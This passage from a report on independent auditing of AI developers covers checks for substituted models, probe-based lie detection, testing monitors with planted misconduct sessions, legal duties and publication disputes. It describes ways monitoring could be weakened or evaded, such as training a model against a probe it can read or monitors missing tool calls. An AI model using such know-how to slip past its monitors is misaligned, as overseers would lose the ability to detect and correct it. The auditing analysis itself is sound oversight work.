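A developer could show an auditor a well-behaved model and sell customers a different one. This could happen by accident, because companies update models, system prompts and filters frequently. Goyal and colleagues' test with substituted answers, a small version of the same problem, suggests that access to a model's internals makes deception harder to hide. Inventing activations in every layer that match the query and the answer is much harder than inventing one answer.

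The auditor can compare the two systems by sending both the same prompts. If each system always gives the same answer to a given prompt, and a substitute model would differ on 5% of prompts, then 59 random prompts would give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one difference. Real services often vary their answers at random, so the auditor would have to repeat each prompt or compare output probabilities. The comparison would almost certainly miss a backdoor that affects one prompt in a billion.

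A hash of the audited weights gives a stricter check, because the hash would change if the developer changed the weights. But someone independent must still confirm that the servers customers use have loaded the audited weights. Secure hardware can provide signed evidence of this.

Another possibility is a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer, and it doesn't reveal the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues say such tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can use them reliably at scale.

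Even if the weights match, the developer could monitor differently by using another threshold, leaving some sessions unchecked or ignoring the alarms. An auditor can test the whole process by planting sessions of known misconduct in normal traffic, with the approval of a few senior staff and without telling the monitoring team. If the system flags 90 out of 100, its true detection rate for sessions like these is probably between 83% and 94%. The test doesn't require access to activations, but it covers only the kinds of misconduct the auditor can imitate.

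Audit findings can go out of date within weeks, so Brundage and colleagues recommend that they state the conditions under which they hold and expire when those conditions change. Automated checks could watch for a new model or a changed setting, either of which would prompt another review.

### Ways to share signals without handing them over

| Arrangement | What the auditor can do | What the auditor takes away | Main weakness |
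|---|---|---|---|
| On-site work | Read code and records, question staff and run tests on company machines | Notes and agreed results | Needs much staff time and suits only a few auditors |
| Remote interface | Run approved tests on internals while the weights stay with the developer | Test results | The developer controls the interface |
| Sealed computing environment | Run its own software on the real model and data | Only the results both sides agreed to release | Hard to operate with very large models |
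| Auditor's probe, run by the developer | Test for a property of its own choice | Scores from its own probe | The developer may see the probe |
| Released scores | Check thresholds and alarm rates | Scores from the developer's probes | The auditor has to trust the probes and the scores |

Outside auditors can do the most on site, where they can follow an unexpected clue from a log to the code and then to the engineer who wrote it. Charnock and colleagues list protections that other industries use, such as escorts, reading rooms, temporary accounts and records of every file opened. A remote interface can serve more auditors, but it supports only the tests the developer's engineers have prepared for.

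In a sealed environment, the auditor can bring software that the developer can't read, and the developer can supply a model that the auditor can't copy. However, Charnock and colleagues note that these environments require all parties to be online at the same time.

Sending a probe to the developer is simpler than transferring activations to the auditor. A linear probe for vectors of 8,192 numbers takes up about 16 kilobytes, while the activations from one long session can take up several gigabytes. The developer runs the probe and returns the scores. But the auditor first has to train the probe, which requires activations from labelled examples. The auditor could do this at the developer's site, or give the developer the examples and have the developer train the probe.

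A developer that can read the probe could train its model to evade it, deliberately or not. To prevent this, the auditor could run the probe in a sealed environment or use each probe only once. The developer also has to limit how many probes the auditor sends, because each exact score from a linear probe gives one equation about the activation vector. With scores from 8,192 independent probes on the same token, the auditor could solve for every number in an 8,192-dimensional vector. Rounding the scores, or returning only the highest score from each session, makes this much harder.

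A developer exposes the least by releasing only the scores from its own probes. If the auditor supplies the test sessions and knows which ones are bad, it could still use those scores to measure the probes' detection and false positive rates without seeing any activations. It couldn't investigate a form of deception that the probes weren't designed to detect.

Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that a developer could compromise in that case by releasing activations from just one layer on artificial sessions. In their lie detection tests, one layer near the output gave almost all the benefit of full access. But one layer would be less suitable for checking whether the developer had substituted answers, because the layers nearest the input and the output each helped with that.

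### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the clearest general duty is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which applies to companies that have signed it. According to Charnock and colleagues, signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Some evaluators of Claude models received a week, about a quarter of that time.

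The code does not specify which internals an evaluator should receive. Under the code, appropriate access may mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these terms to their three packages, but that is their interpretation. An evaluator would therefore have difficulty using the code to insist on access to activations.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition is narrow, covering death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face began during an evaluation and did not trigger the duty to report. A duty to report also does not by itself require developers to admit an auditor, who would need the right to examine the records behind the report.

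Other American laws require audits or related assessments for particular uses of AI. Goyal and colleagues cite New York City's law on automated hiring tools and a California law on companion chatbots and children's safety, which the governor signed in September 2026. Laws like these are unlikely to help someone audit how a developer monitors its own coding agents.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would go further. House members introduced it on 23 July 2026, and in late November Goyal and colleagues still described its audit requirements as proposed. According to Fortune (2026), the bill would establish licensed Independent Verification Organizations so that companies would no longer assess themselves. Nolan (2026) reports that it has bipartisan support and would place oversight in a civilian-led framework. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, wants oversight kept out of the national security agencies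 so that the public can see and question it.

Until Congress passes such a law, federal review in the United States depends mainly on cooperation. The Next Web reports that officials reduced a planned mandatory 90-day review of new models to a voluntary 30-day window. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but that pledge alone does not determine what the auditors will see.

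### Who decides what an audit may publish

Access does the public limited good if the auditor can't report what it found. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence a few days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that in private negotiations both companies had sought significant control over publication. Its sources were two people familiar with the talks.

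The companies feared that evaluators working inside them could take secrets to competitors. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The second measure would protect secrets but make it harder for one team to compare developers' monitors.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes replies from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but new firms need its approval for their reports until they are more familiar with its models. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve reports as a whole, though it usually removes confidential details. If it makes large cuts, evaluators can disclose that.

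A right to remove secrets can easily be used to remove bad news, because the same detail may be both. For example, an auditor's finding that a monitor ignored a certain kind of tool call would be important to the public and useful to an attacker. Reuters' sources say such cases can lead to arguments and redactions.

Auditors can reduce the damage from redactions by saying how much the removed material matters. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't check this, but they know that the investigators saw the missing passages and judged their importance. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator, while publishing a redacted version. An auditor that found a monitor had missed a tenth of all tool calls could publish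 that figure at once and withhold which calls were missed until the developer had fixed the gap.
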